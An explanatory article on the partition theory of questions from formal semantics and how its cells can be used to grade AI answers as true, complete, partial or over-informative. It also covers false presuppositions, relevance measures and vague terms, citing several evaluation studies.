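# Scoring AI answers with the partition theory of questions

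## Questions as partitions of possible worlds

The partition theory of questions comes from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies meaning with the tools of logic. It models the meaning of a question as a division of all the ways the world could be into regions, one for each complete answer. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof of the University of Amsterdam developed the theory in the early 1980s from ideas that the philosopher Charles Hamblin published in 1958. Linguists are its main users, but it reached computing early. *Logical Foundations for Question Answering* (Scha, 1983), a thesis from the Philips Research Laboratories in Eindhoven, already discusses both Hamblin's proposal and Groenendijk and Stokhof's. With the theory, anyone who marks answers as right, wrong or incomplete can write down a definition of the complete answer before seeing any reply.

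### Worlds and propositions

A possible world is one complete way things could be. In one world, Ann signs a contract on a rainy Tuesday. In another, everything is the same except that the sun is out, and in a third, she doesn't sign. Exactly one possible world is actual. Using the idea doesn't require believing that the others are real places or being able to describe one in full. In *Questions*, a chapter for a handbook of logic and language, Groenendijk and Stokhof introduce a world as just an assignment of true or false to the sentences of a simple logical language.

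A proposition is the content of a sentence, and the theory models it as the set of worlds in which the sentence is true. The proposition that Ann signed is the set of all worlds in which she signed, whatever else happens in them. The proposition that Ann and Ben both signed is more informative, so it contains fewer worlds. It entails that Ann signed because every world in it is also in the first set.

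Questions do not fit this scheme directly, because a question is neither true nor false. Dekker, Aloni and Groenendijk (2016), in their survey *Questions*, propose that a question's meaning lies in its "answerhood conditions", much as a statement's meaning lies in its truth conditions. A hearer understands a statement if they know what the world would have to be like for it to be true, and understands a question if they know what would count as an answer to it in any given circumstances.

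### From Hamblin's answers to cells

The parallel goes back to Hamblin, who worked in both philosophy and early computer science. According to a letter from the computer scientist Peter McBurney, reproduced in von Fintel (2003), Hamblin's doctoral thesis, written a few years before the 1958 paper, criticised Claude Shannon's theory of information for leaving out meaning and already used possible worlds to describe questions and responses. The 1958 paper stated the main idea as a postulate, quoted in *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014): "knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question."

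This postulate doesn't specify what counts as an answer. Hamblin added two more, as Groenendijk and Stokhof set them out. The first is that an answer is a statement, and the second is that the possible answers to a question form an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive possibilities. Groenendijk and Stokhof take the first to mean that even a fragment such as "Ann" or "by train", which is how people mostly reply, conveys a proposition when it answers a question. The second implies that each world belongs to exactly one answer, since exhaustive answers cover every world and mutually exclusive answers share none. The answers therefore divide the set of worlds into separate pieces. This assumes that every question has exactly one complete true answer in each world, which Groenendijk and Stokhof concede may not hold for some questions.

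Hamblin later moved away from the partition view in *Questions in Montague English* (1973), which extended a formal grammar by the logician Richard Montague to cover questions. In this account, "who walks" stands for the set of propositions that Mary walks, that John walks, and so on for every individual. These propositions do not exclude one another, since Mary and John can both walk. Hamblin noted the change in a footnote: "Either account is tenable."

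Suppose Ann and Ben signed a contract and Cal did not, and someone asks, "Which of Ann, Ben and Cal signed the contract?" The 1973 account gives three possible answers: "Ann signed", "Ben signed" and "Cal signed". The partition theory gives eight, one for each combination of signers, including none.

| Cell: who signed | "Ann signed" | "Ben signed" | "Cal signed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | false | false | false |
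| Ann only | true | false | false |
| Ben only | false | true | false |
| Cal only | false | false | true |
| Ann and Ben only (the true cell) | true | true | false |
| Ann and Cal only | true | false | true |
| Ben and Cal only | false | true | true |
| All three | true | true | true |

The rows are the eight pieces, which the theory calls cells, and the columns are Hamblin's three answers. "Ann signed" is true in four cells, and "Ben signed" is also true in two of those. As things stand, two of Hamblin's answers are true, but neither is complete, and none of the three would be true if nobody had signed. Each row specifies whether each of the three answers is true.

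To get from the columns to the rows, we put two worlds in the same cell whenever exactly the same Hamblin answers are true in both. The columns can't be uniquely recovered from the rows, because the three statements "Ann did not sign", "Ben did not sign" and "Cal did not sign" would produce the same eight rows.

One reason to prefer the rows is that "possible answer" is a vague notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions* gives the example of someone who asks who is coming to dinner and might hear "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Only the first kind of reply counts as a possible answer in Hamblin's 1973 account, and it is hard to say why the others don't. People usually have a much clearer sense of what the true and exhaustive answer would be in a given situation, and a cell represents that answer.

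Another reason comes from sentences about knowledge. The linguist Lauri Karttunen proposed in 1977 that to know who called is to know all the true answers of Hamblin's kind. Dekker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case that also applies to the contract. Suppose a clerk believes that all three people signed, but only Ann and Ben did. By Karttunen's test the clerk knows who signed, which seems wrong. Groenendijk and Stokhof concluded that knowing who signed means knowing, for each person, whether he or she signed. That amounts to knowing which row is the true one.

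The evidence from usage only partly supports this argument. Dekker and colleagues also report experiments by Cremers and Chemla (2014) in which "know" allowed a weaker reading as well as the strict one. The partition theory predicts only the strict reading. On the weaker reading, the knower must be right about everyone who did the thing and have no false beliefs about the rest. The clerk who thinks Cal signed still fails, but a clerk who is right about Ann and Ben and has no opinion about Cal passes the weaker test and fails the strict one.

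### Cells, equivalence and variables

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, a set of lecture notes, define a partition by three conditions. Let W be a set of worlds. A partition of W is a set of subsets of W, the cells, such that

- no cell is empty,
- no two different cells share a world,
- the cells together contain every world in W.

The last two conditions guarantee that the actual world lies in exactly one cell. That is the true cell.

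The same object has two other descriptions, and both are useful later. The first uses a relation between worlds. Write w ~ v when the same people signed in w as in v. Every world stands in this relation to itself. If w ~ v then v ~ w, and if w ~ v and v ~ u then w ~ u. Logicians call a relation with these three properties an equivalence relation. Now collect, for each world w, all the worlds equivalent to it:

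[w] = {v in W : v ~ w}

Each such class contains w itself, so none is empty and together they cover W. If two classes share a world, every world in one is equivalent to every world in the other through the shared world, so they are the same class. The classes therefore form a partition. Conversely, any partition yields an equivalence relation in which two worlds are equivalent when they lie in the same cell. The relation can be read as indifference, an interpretation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hulstijn (1997). Someone who only wants to know who signed does not care whether it rained that day, so two worlds that differ only in the weather go into the same cell.

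The last way to describe a partition is with a variable, which assigns a value to every world. Let X(w) be the set of people among Ann, Ben and Cal who signed in world w. Each cell is then the set of worlds in which X takes a particular value, and the true cell is the one where X = {Ann, Ben}. The partition depends only on which worlds share a value, so numbering the sets of signers from 1 to 8 would leave the cells unchanged.

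The variable also makes the cells easy to count. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984), a "who" question has one cell for each set of people that its predicate could apply to. Three candidates give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, and ten give 1,024, too many to draw in a table. Shared background knowledge can lower the count. If everyone assumes that at least one of the three candidates signed, W excludes the worlds in which nobody did, and seven cells remain.

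A yes/no question has two cells. For "Did Ann sign?", one cell contains the four rows with "true" in Ann's column, and the other contains the remaining four. "Did Ann not sign?" has the same two cells, so in this theory it is the same question.

The question "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks for a single value, the identity of the President. It has one cell for each person who might have held the office. Jimmy Carter's cell is the true one, and Gerald Ford's is one of the false ones. Hamblin's answers coincide with the cells here because "Carter was President" and "Ford was President" cannot both be true if there was exactly one President. The two accounts differ only when several candidates can qualify at once. For worlds with no President or with two, Groenendijk and Stokhof allow either leaving them out of W or giving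 them a special cell of their own.

### When one question refines another

"Who signed?" (from here on, short for the question about Ann, Ben and Cal) is intuitively a bigger question than "Did Ann sign?" In the partition theory, the bigger question refines the smaller one. One question refines another when every cell of the first lies wholly inside some cell of the second. Of the eight cells of "Who signed?", four lie inside the "yes" cell of "Did Ann sign?" and four inside the "no" cell, so anyone with a complete answer to the first question also has a complete answer to the second. Groenendijk and Stokhof treat refinement as entailment between questions, by analogy with entailment between statements.

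Entailment between two statements does not guarantee refinement between the corresponding yes/no questions. "Ann and Ben both signed" entails "Ann signed", but "Did Ann and Ben both sign?" does not refine "Did Ann sign?". The "no" cell of the first question contains both worlds in which Ann signed without Ben and worlds in which she did not sign at all, so only a "yes" to the first question settles the second.

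Questions can also be combined by overlaying their partitions and keeping every non-empty overlap between cells. Dekker and colleagues illustrate this with a rectangle of worlds. A vertical line separates the worlds in which Anna is in Copenhagen from those in which she is not, and a horizontal line does the same for Ben. The four resulting regions are the cells of "Who is in Copenhagen?" when only those two people matter. For the contract, "Did Ann sign?" gives two cells, adding "Did Ben sign?" makes four, and adding "Did Cal sign?" makes eight. The combined question refines each of the original questions. Combining "Did any of the three sign?" with "Did Ann sign?" gives three cells instead of four, since there is no world in which nobody signed and Ann did.

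Groenendijk and Stokhof observe that yes/no questions are enough to build every question with more than one cell in this way. Refinement only partially orders the questions about a given set of worlds, since many pairs, such as "Did Ann sign?" and "Did Ben sign?", are not comparable. The coarsest question has a single cell, for example "Did Ann either sign or not sign?", which nobody needs to ask. The finest question gives every world its own cell, and Groenendijk and Stokhof suggest phrasing it as "What is the world like?"

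### One cell, many wordings

A cell does not depend on how an answer is worded. If the question concerns these three people, "Ann and Ben did, Cal didn't", "everyone except Cal" and "only Cal failed to sign" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they pick out the same cell. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that a question can therefore have a single complete true answer even though people can answer it in many ways.

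Conversely, two questions can have the same partition even though the same short reply means different things as an answer to each. Groenendijk and Stokhof compare the question of which of John, Bill and Mary will go to a party with the question of which of them will not. Any proposition that completely settles one settles the other, so the two questions have the same partition. Yet the reply "John and Mary" means that those two will go if it answers the first question, and that they will stay away if it answers the second. Similarly, "Ann and Ben" is the correct reply to "Who signed?" but a wrong one to "Who did not sign?", although both questions have the same eight cells. Interpreting a short reply therefore requires the question's predicate as well as its partition, and Groenendijk and Stokhof accept that a full theory must supply both.

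The partition is useful to a grader because its cells follow from the question, so the grader can list them before seeing any answers. The grader then interprets each reply as the set of worlds it describes. Whether the reply answers the question depends only on where that set falls among the cells. A system that replies "everyone except Cal" gets the same mark as one that says the same thing in a full sentence. When two graders disagree, they can find out whether they read the reply differently or had different questions in mind.

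## Testing whether an answer is true, complete or partial

With the cells written down, a grader can test any reply in five steps:

1. State the cells of the question.
2. State the proposition that the reply expresses, including anything in it that goes beyond the question.
3. List the cells the reply leaves open, which are those that share at least one world with the proposition.
4. Check whether the true cell is on the list.
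5. Count the cells on the list.

The fourth step shows whether the reply is right about what the question asked, and the fifth shows how much of the question it settles. A reply that leaves only one cell open is a complete answer. A reply that rules out at least one cell but leaves more than one open is a partial answer. If the reply leaves every cell open, it hasn't answered the question.

Potts (2007), in *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives the third step as a formula. Let P be the proposition, Q the set of cells and q any one cell:

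Ans(P, Q) = {q in Q : P ∩ q ≠ ∅}

P ∩ q is the set of worlds that belong to both P and q, and ∅ is the empty set. For each cell, the grader tries to think of a case in it that would make the reply true. "Ann signed" is true if only Ann and Cal signed, so that cell is open. The reply rules out the cell in which nobody signed, because "Ann signed" is false there.

The table below applies the test to eight replies to "Who signed?" Ann and Ben signed, Cal did not, and the ink was blue. The table takes every reply literally. (Whether a bare "Ann and Ben" implies "nobody else" is a separate problem about lists.)

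| Reply | Cells left open | Count | True cell open? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann and Ben, nobody else" | Ann and Ben only | 1 | yes | true, complete |
| "Ann signed" | Ann only; Ann and Ben only; Ann and Cal only; all three | 4 | yes | true, partial |
| "Cal did not sign" | nobody; Ann only; Ben only; Ann and Ben only | 4 | yes | true, partial |
| "Someone signed" | all except "nobody" | 7 | yes | true, partial |
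| "Cal signed" | Cal only; Ann and Cal only; Ben and Cal only; all three | 4 | no | false, partial |
| "All three signed" | all three | 1 | no | false, complete |
| "Either they signed or they did not" | all eight | 8 | yes | true, but no answer |
| "Only Ann and Ben, in blue ink" | Ann and Ben only | 1 | yes | true, complete, over-informative |

"All three signed" counts as complete even though it is false. People usually mean "complete" as praise, but this use of the word distinguishes a system that names the wrong signers from one that gives a vague reply. Replies can also differ in ways that the number of open cells doesn't show. "Ann signed" and "Cal did not sign" each leave four cells open, but not the same four. A reply that contains both statements leaves only two open, Ann alone and Ann with Ben.

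Without a list of cells, people struggle to agree on whether an answer is partial or complete. For *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), annotators read dialogues and graded whether the later conversation answered questions that had come up earlier. They agreed most about unanswered questions. They often disagreed about whether an answer was partial or full, which the paper attributes mainly to complex and implicit questions. Counting cells would remove some of this disagreement, but only if the graders can first agree on the cells, which is difficult when the question is implicit.

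### Two definitions of an answer

The question is not about the ink, so the last reply in the table goes beyond it. Whether that reply counts as an answer depends on the definition of "answer".

Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, use a strict test. A proposition answers a question if the question refines the yes/no question of whether that proposition is true. Every cell must lie wholly inside or wholly outside the proposition, so the proposition is a union of cells. "Ann signed" passes because it is the union of four cells. Eight cells have 2⁸ = 256 unions, including the union of no cells and that of all eight. Apart from those two, the eight single cells are complete answers and the other 246 unions are partial answers.

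Shan and ten Cate also prove a result that lets a grader apply the definition without thinking about worlds. A sentence is an answer in the strict sense exactly when it is logically equivalent to one built from instances of the question, using words such as "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". The building blocks can also include statements about which individuals are identical. For the contract, the instances are "Ann signed", "Ben signed" and "Cal signed". "Someone signed" is an answer because it is equivalent to "Ann signed or Ben signed or Cal signed".

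The wording of a reply can be misleading, since only logical equivalence matters. "If 2+2=4 then John is friendly, otherwise it is raining" counts as an answer to "Is John friendly?" because it is logically equivalent to "John is friendly."

The blue-ink reply has no such paraphrase. It is true in some of the worlds where only Ann and Ben signed and false in others, so it covers only part of that cell. It is therefore not an answer on the strict definition, even though anyone who believes it knows exactly who signed.

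Under the looser definition, which Agha and Warstadt use in *Non-resolving responses to polar questions*, a reply is a partial answer if it is incompatible with at least one cell, and a resolving answer if it lies wholly inside one. They worded both definitions to include what they call "over answers", such as "Jane had them for lunch" in reply to the question of who ate the cookies. This reply rules out every cell in which Jane did not eat them, and it also rules out some worlds within the remaining cells, such as worlds in which she ate them for breakfast.

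The choice between the definitions matters a great deal for grading chatbots, because much of what they write goes beyond the core answer. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) sorted the text of 500 responses to mostly factual questions into six categories. On average, the core answer made up about 42% of a response, additional information about 21%, irrelevant material 18% and explanations 11.5%.

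Those models are now old, but newer work describes the same tendency. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares chatbot answers with the human answers that askers had accepted, using questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. It classes 69.1% of the chatbot answers as verbose, against 5.8% of the human ones. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) reports that models tend to give exhaustive answers even when users ask for something narrow, and attributes this to training in which longer answers seem more helpful.

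Even under the strict definition, an answer can include "I hope that helps!" or a summary of what it has already stated, because neither adds anything to the proposition. But Poddar and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" and adds that the city is a centre of art and culture. That addition rules out some of the possibilities in the Paris cell but not others, so the reply is no longer an answer in the strict sense. A grader who applied the strict definition to ordinary chatbot prose would have to reject a large share of correct replies.

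The looser definition has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't penalise padding. Potts points out that once a reply leaves only one cell open, adding detail can't change the number of open cells. If the question is "Is Sam happy at his new job?", the replies "Yes" and "Yes, and he hasn't been to jail yet" both leave one cell open.

In *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, Groenendijk and Stokhof rank answers, and a good answer must first be true. Of two good answers, the better one leaves open only some of the cells that the other leaves open. If both leave open the same cells, the better one is the weaker, which adds less beyond what the question asks. "Only Ann and Ben" ranks above the same reply with a detail about the ink added, although both are complete.

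This ranking isn't always right, because people often want more than they literally ask for. If someone asks whether Ali is in room 443, the normal reply is "No, she's in room 434". Potts suggests that such a reply addresses a finer question, namely which room Ali is in. Before marking an answer down for extra information, a grader should consider whether the asker had a finer question in mind.

Another option is to score extras separately. The grading prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for evaluating question answering in businesses, divides the number of relevant statements by the total. If "Only Ann and Ben signed" and "They used blue ink" count as two statements, the reply scores one half, even if both are correct. The same prompt treats an empty answer or "I don't know" as trivially relevant, so a relevance score is useful only alongside a check on which cells the reply leaves open.

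### Truth as a whole and truth on the question

If the ink was black, the reply "Only Ann and Ben, in blue ink" is false. But it still passes the fourth step of the test. The true cell contains every world in which only Ann and Ben signed, including those in which they used blue ink, so the reply leaves that cell open.

A reply can therefore be true in two senses. Let w be the actual world and [w] the true cell.

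- P is true as a whole if w is in P.
- P is true on the question if P ∩ [w] ≠ ∅.

If P is a union of cells, the two always agree, because the true cell [w] contains the actual world w and lies either wholly inside P or wholly outside it. They can differ only when P cuts through the true cell. Even then, a reply that is true as a whole is also true on the question, because w belongs to both P and [w].

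Another way to test whether a reply is true on the question is to replace it with the union of the cells it leaves open. This removes the claim about the ink and leaves "Only Ann and Ben signed", which is true.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo defends a similar idea in *Aboutness* (2014). He retells a story by Joseph Ullian and Nelson Goodman about a man called Jones who is on trial for murder. Jones's lawyer admits that the main defence witness's testimony was false and was about Jones, but insists that it was not false about Jones. The judge calls this nonsense. Yablo thinks the lawyer has a point, because in some contexts it may be enough for a statement to be true in what it says about the subject under discussion.

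This excuse needs limits, because nearly every false statement implies something true, as "All three signed" implies "Someone signed". Yablo responds that not every consequence of a statement is part of it. "Snow is white" implies "Snow is white or expensive", but does not contain it as a part. The cell test limits the excuse differently, by considering everything the reply implies about the question. "All three signed" leaves open only the cell in which all three signed, so it is false on the question, even if it deserves some credit for being right about Ann and Ben.

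One reason to score truth on the question is that irrelevant claims can otherwise outweigh the relevant one. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory report that gives a specimen's electrical resistance as 10 ohms when the measured value is 100. This claim scores 0.1 on the paper's scale, where a perfect match scores 1. The report also contains correct statements about marks on the specimen holder. With nine of these, a plain average over all the claims is (0.1 + 9) / 10 = 0.91, and with 99 it is 0.991, even though the answer to the question is still just as wrong.

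Another good reason to score the whole reply is that people read and believe the extras too. Someone who wants to tell the original contract from a photocopy might rely on the colour of the ink. People are also less likely to check a detail they didn't ask about. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting fabricated content in replies based on software tools, contains replies with extras of this kind. One of its prompts is an instruction for a model to report a tool's output correctly and then add plausible details that the output doesn't support. In the prompt's example, the tool's output is sunny weather and 25°C, and the reply adds that this is typical for the region in summer, which might be true but isn't supported by the output.

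Truth on the question is the better measure of whether a system found out who signed. If the grade is meant to show whether someone can safely copy the reply into a document, truth as a whole is better, but the five steps don't test for it, so the grader must separately check any claims that go beyond the question.

Truth on the question also depends on which worlds the grader includes. Suppose the grader leaves out worlds with blue ink because everyone knows that the office has only black pens. The blue-ink reply is then true in none of the remaining worlds, so it leaves no cell open and fails the fourth step even though it names the right signers. To avoid this, the grader should include worlds that differ on matters the question doesn't ask about, even if the grader knows the facts about those matters.

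### Tautologies and contradictions

"Either they signed or they did not" is a tautology, a statement that is true in every world, so it is the union of all eight cells. "Ann signed and did not sign" is a contradiction, true in no world, which makes it the union of no cells. On the strict definition, both are answers to every question. Shan and ten Cate agree that neither is an appropriate reply, but they accept this result because excluding these trivial cases would complicate the theory.

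The looser definition excludes the tautology, which rules out no cells, but allows the contradiction, which rules out all eight. The contradiction even counts as a resolving answer under Agha and Warstadt's definition, because it is the empty set, which is a subset of every cell.

Groenendijk and Stokhof's notion of a partial answer excludes both contradictions and tautologies. In *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, a reply is a partial answer if adding it to the asker's information reduces the number of open cells. A reply that is incompatible with that information leaves it unchanged, and a contradiction is incompatible with any information. A tautology also leaves it unchanged, because it adds no information. Shan and ten Cate link the two exclusions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A contradiction breaks the maxim of Quality, which requires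 speakers to be truthful, and a tautology breaks the maxim of Quantity, which requires them to be informative enough.

The term "partial" can be confusing because Groenendijk and Stokhof's definition, like Agha and Warstadt's, also covers complete answers. A reply that rules out seven of the eight cells is complete because only one cell is left, and it is also partial because it has reduced the number of cells. A grader who wants "partial" to mean "incomplete" must add the condition that more than one cell stays open.

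Wiśniewski (2015) notes in *Semantics of Questions* that the field has no agreed names for the different kinds of answer. In that chapter's account of the partition theory, an answer is any proposition that entails a cell, so "Ann signed" is not an answer to "Who signed?". The next table compares the four definitions, assuming that the asker starts with no information.

| Reply | Union of cells (Shan and ten Cate) | Rules out a cell (Agha and Warstadt) | Entails a cell (Wiśniewski) | Reduces the open cells (Groenendijk and Stokhof) |
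|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann and Ben, nobody else" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Ann signed" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Only Ann and Ben, in blue ink" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Either they signed or they did not" | yes | no | no | no |
| "Ann signed and did not sign" | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only the last column matches what most graders would probably want. The five-step test gives the same results, provided the grader fails any reply that leaves no cells open.

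### Evidence that rules out no cell

"Ann was abroad that week" is compatible with all eight cells, because Ann could have signed by courier. The reply therefore gets the same count as a tautology and is not an answer under any of the four definitions, even though it looks like useful information about who signed.

Background knowledge can change this. If everyone knows that the signers had to be in the office that week, no remaining world has Ann both abroad and among the signers. The reply that she was abroad then rules out the four cells in which she signed, which makes it a partial answer. It is also false on the question, because one of those cells is the true one.

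The missing premise may also come from the reply itself. "If Ann was abroad that week, she didn't sign" rules out no cell by itself, since she may have been at home. Combined with "Ann was abroad that week", it rules out four cells. A grader who tested the two sentences separately would find that neither rules out a cell, so the grader should combine all the sentences of a reply into one proposition before listing the cells.

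Conditional replies cause trouble with yes/no questions. A yes/no question has only two cells, so any reply that rules one out settles the question, and no reply can answer it only in part. Groenendijk and Stokhof found this unsatisfactory, because a conditional can at least tell the asker what to find out next. Agha and Warstadt give the example of answering "Should we cancel the picnic?" with "If it rains." They propose counting a reply as relevant if either it or its negation rules out a cell. "If it rains" passes because "We should cancel if it rains" is false only if it rains and we shouldn't cancel, so its negation rules out "yes." "Ann was abroad that week" still fails, since neither it nor its negation settles anything about the signatures.

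People treat such evidence as helpful, to varying degrees. For *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, Warstadt and Agha wrote 150 short dialogues around ten yes/no questions. In one, a burglar asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house. The replies range from "The whole family is inside the house" through "I heard voices coming from inside" and "There's a light on" to "The house has two entrances". Some participants estimated how likely a "yes" was before the reply, others estimated how likely it was afterwards, and others rated how helpful the reply was.

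The ratings covered the whole scale. They should have clustered at its two ends if only replies that rule out a cell were relevant. When the family seemed to have left on holiday, participants put the chance that someone was inside at 12% before the reply about voices and 60% after it. They rated that reply 0.96 out of 1 for helpfulness, although it rules out neither "yes" nor "no".

The experiment didn't produce a good replacement for the yes-or-no notion of relevance. Warstadt and Agha tested two measures from information theory. Entropy reduction measures how much less uncertain the asker becomes. It gives the reply about voices a negative value, because moving from 12% to 60% leaves the asker less sure. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. It handles that case better, but undervalues replies that confirm what the asker already suspected. Both correlated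 only weakly with the helpfulness ratings, at 0.34 and 0.37. The probability of "yes" after the reply did better, at 0.57, but partly because the replies, by design, either favoured "yes" or were neutral.

Hartzell (2025), in *Representing Relevance*, derives a measure from six axioms instead. In the main example, two doctors think there is a 50% chance that a patient has a certain genetic trait, and a blood test raises this to 90%. The result excludes neither possibility, so it is irrelevant on the standard definition, though it could be enough to decide on a treatment. Hartzell's measure adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, which equals the sum of (x − y) × ln(x / y) over all cells, where x and y are a cell's probabilities before and after the reply. The blood test scores about 0.88, and a shift from 50% to 50.01% scores about 0.00000004.

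The measure becomes infinite when a reply reduces a cell's probability to zero, so it can't compare two replies that each rule out a cell. Hartzell uses it to extend the standard definition to evidence that only shifts probabilities. Such evidence counts as relevant if its score exceeds a threshold that depends on what is at stake. "Ann was abroad that week" might therefore be relevant in a forgery trial but not in casual conversation, even if it shifted the probabilities equally in both.

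## Questions that have no usable partition

The five-step test needs at least two cells with clear boundaries, exactly one of which must be true regardless of the reply. Some questions don't meet these conditions, and applying the test to them gives unreliable results. Correct replies may fail, irrelevant ones may pass, and two careful graders who know the same facts may disagree. Before scoring, the grader has to change the cells, reword the question or omit the question.

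### False presuppositions

"When did Ann sign her second contract?" has one cell for each date on which she might have signed it. If she signed only one contract, none of these cells contains the actual world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, defines a question's presupposition as a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. Here, the presupposition is that Ann signed a second contract. A reply that denies it, such as "There was no second contract", is a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count among a question's direct answers. A grader can find a presupposition by looking for a statement that follows from every cell on the list, and can then check whether it is true.

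Presuppositions can be easy to miss. *Partition by exhaustification* (Fox 2018) discusses a proposal by the linguist Veneeta Dayal that "Which girl came to the party?" presupposes that exactly one girl came. With three candidates, that removes five of the eight cells. "Which girls came?" presupposes only that at least one did, which removes one. On this proposal, "Which person signed?", asked about Ann, Ben and Cal, has three cells, one for each sole signer. If Ann and Ben both signed, none of the three is true.

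As with the worlds that have no President, a grader can either leave out the worlds in which the presupposition fails or give them a cell of their own. The method for leaving them out, which *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* describes for any smaller set of worlds J, is to cut each cell of the question Q down to the part inside J and discard the empty ones:

Q restricted to J = {q ∩ J : q in Q and q ∩ J ≠ ∅}

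To compare the two, suppose that any second contract would date from 2025. That gives 365 cells, one for each day, and adding a cell for "there was none" makes 366. The table shows how four replies fare if Ann signed only one contract.

| Reply | Only worlds with a second contract | With a cell for "there was none" |
|---|---|---|
| "There was no second contract" | leaves no cell open; fails | leaves 1 open; true, complete |
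| "On 3 May" | leaves 1 open; false, complete | leaves 1 open; false, complete |
| "If there was one, she signed it in May" | leaves 31 open; false, partial | leaves 32 open; true, partial |
| "I found no record of one" | leaves all 365 open; no answer | leaves all 366 open; no answer |

If the grader considers only worlds where the question's presupposition is true, an answer that corrects the presupposition scores the same as a contradiction. An invented date scores slightly better because it counts as complete. Restricting the worlds is therefore safe only when the grader has already checked that the presupposition is true. Adding a cell for the worlds where it is false gives the correction full marks.

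If the system replies "Ann has never signed a contract", the reply lies wholly inside the added cell, so it is true on the question even though Ann did sign one. A grader can avoid this by splitting the cell into "she signed exactly one" and "she signed none". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a plain partition can't distinguish answers that dispel a question from answers that settle it as the asker intended. Its example is "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", to which someone might reply that Ann isn't coming. The added cell looks like any other, so a grader who wants to report corrections separately must label it.

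Researchers who test language models on questions with false presuppositions often use a simpler version of the added cell. A grading prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) scores a reply 1 if it corrects or rejects the presupposition and 0 if it accepts it. This works on trick questions, but it can't detect a system that also rejects true presuppositions.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested for both errors. They compared several ways of getting models to catch false presuppositions, using four sets of questions that mixed sound and faulty ones. Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a clear, well-explained correction for a faulty question and a normal answer with no attempted correction for a sound one. The methods that did best on faulty questions tended to do worst on sound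 ones.

The main cause was the models' weak fact-checking. The team gave models individual presuppositions and asked whether each was true. On presuppositions from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. It did better overall on presuppositions built from an encyclopedic database, recognising 94% of the false ones and accepting 76% of the true ones.

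How much this matters depends on how often people ask faulty questions. In a sample of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 13. They therefore weighted the two scores as

0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

where F is the average on faulty questions and T the average on sound ones. A method that scores 5 on faulty questions and 4 on sound ones gets 4.13. One that scores only 2 on faulty questions but 5 on sound ones gets 4.61. With this weighting, simply asking the model the question beat every method for catching false presuppositions. The share of faulty questions may be higher in medicine or law, where askers know less, and a missed correction there may do more harm than an unnecessary one. The formula takes no account of harm.

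Models without such methods make the opposite error. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of recommendation requests, each with a sound version and one with a flawed premise. The models caught 49.45% of the flaws and raised false alarms on only 0.55% of the sound requests. Adding a "there was none" cell to every question, sound or faulty, lets a scorer mark both errors. If there was a second contract, replying that there wasn't one is a complete but false answer, just as a wrong date would be.

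The wording of the question also matters. For *PhantomBench* (2026), Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked 23 models about some or all of these names and counted an answer as a failure if it treated the thing as real. On a subset of invented technical terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 6.3% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, 14.1% when asked for a date and 41.6% when asked what the term meant. "It doesn't exist" is an ordinary cell in the partition of the first question, whereas it is a corrective answer to the other two.

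Jung and Gonen counted any refusal to answer as a success, so "I'm not sure" and "There is no such thing" got the same mark. The cell test separates them, since only the second rules anything out. Whether a system can honestly deny the existence of something missing from its own model of the world is a separate problem. Successful replies can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 of them by hand and found invented or incorrect information in 17.2%, which made those replies false as a whole even though what they said on the question was true.

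### Vague terms

Two graders who both know that Ben is 181 cm tall may still disagree about whether "yes" is the correct answer to "Is Ben tall?", even though it looks like a yes/no question with two cells. If they disagreed about "Did Ann sign?", they would agree once they had the facts.

The relation that seems natural for grouping worlds into cells, that the difference in Ben's height is too small to affect whether he is tall, isn't transitive. It is therefore not an equivalence relation and doesn't produce a partition. A difference of one millimetre is surely too small, but 500 such steps lead from a world in which he is 200 cm tall to one in which he is 150 cm tall. If each step stays within a cell, both worlds are in the same cell, even though he is tall in only one of them.

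According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Groenendijk and Salvador Mascarenhas dropped the transitivity requirement in 2009, partly because people can care about the difference between two worlds without caring how either differs from a third. But the resulting groups of worlds can overlap, so a grader can no longer assume that exactly one cell is true. The approach also failed for some questions that offer three or more alternatives.

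The simplest way to repair "Is Ben tall?" is to set a cutoff. "Is Ben at least 185 cm tall?" has two sharp cells, and it is the right question if, for example, a uniform comes in two sizes divided at 185 cm. Without such a reason, the cutoff is arbitrary, and a system that hasn't been given the cutoff will lose marks for using "tall" in its ordinary sense.

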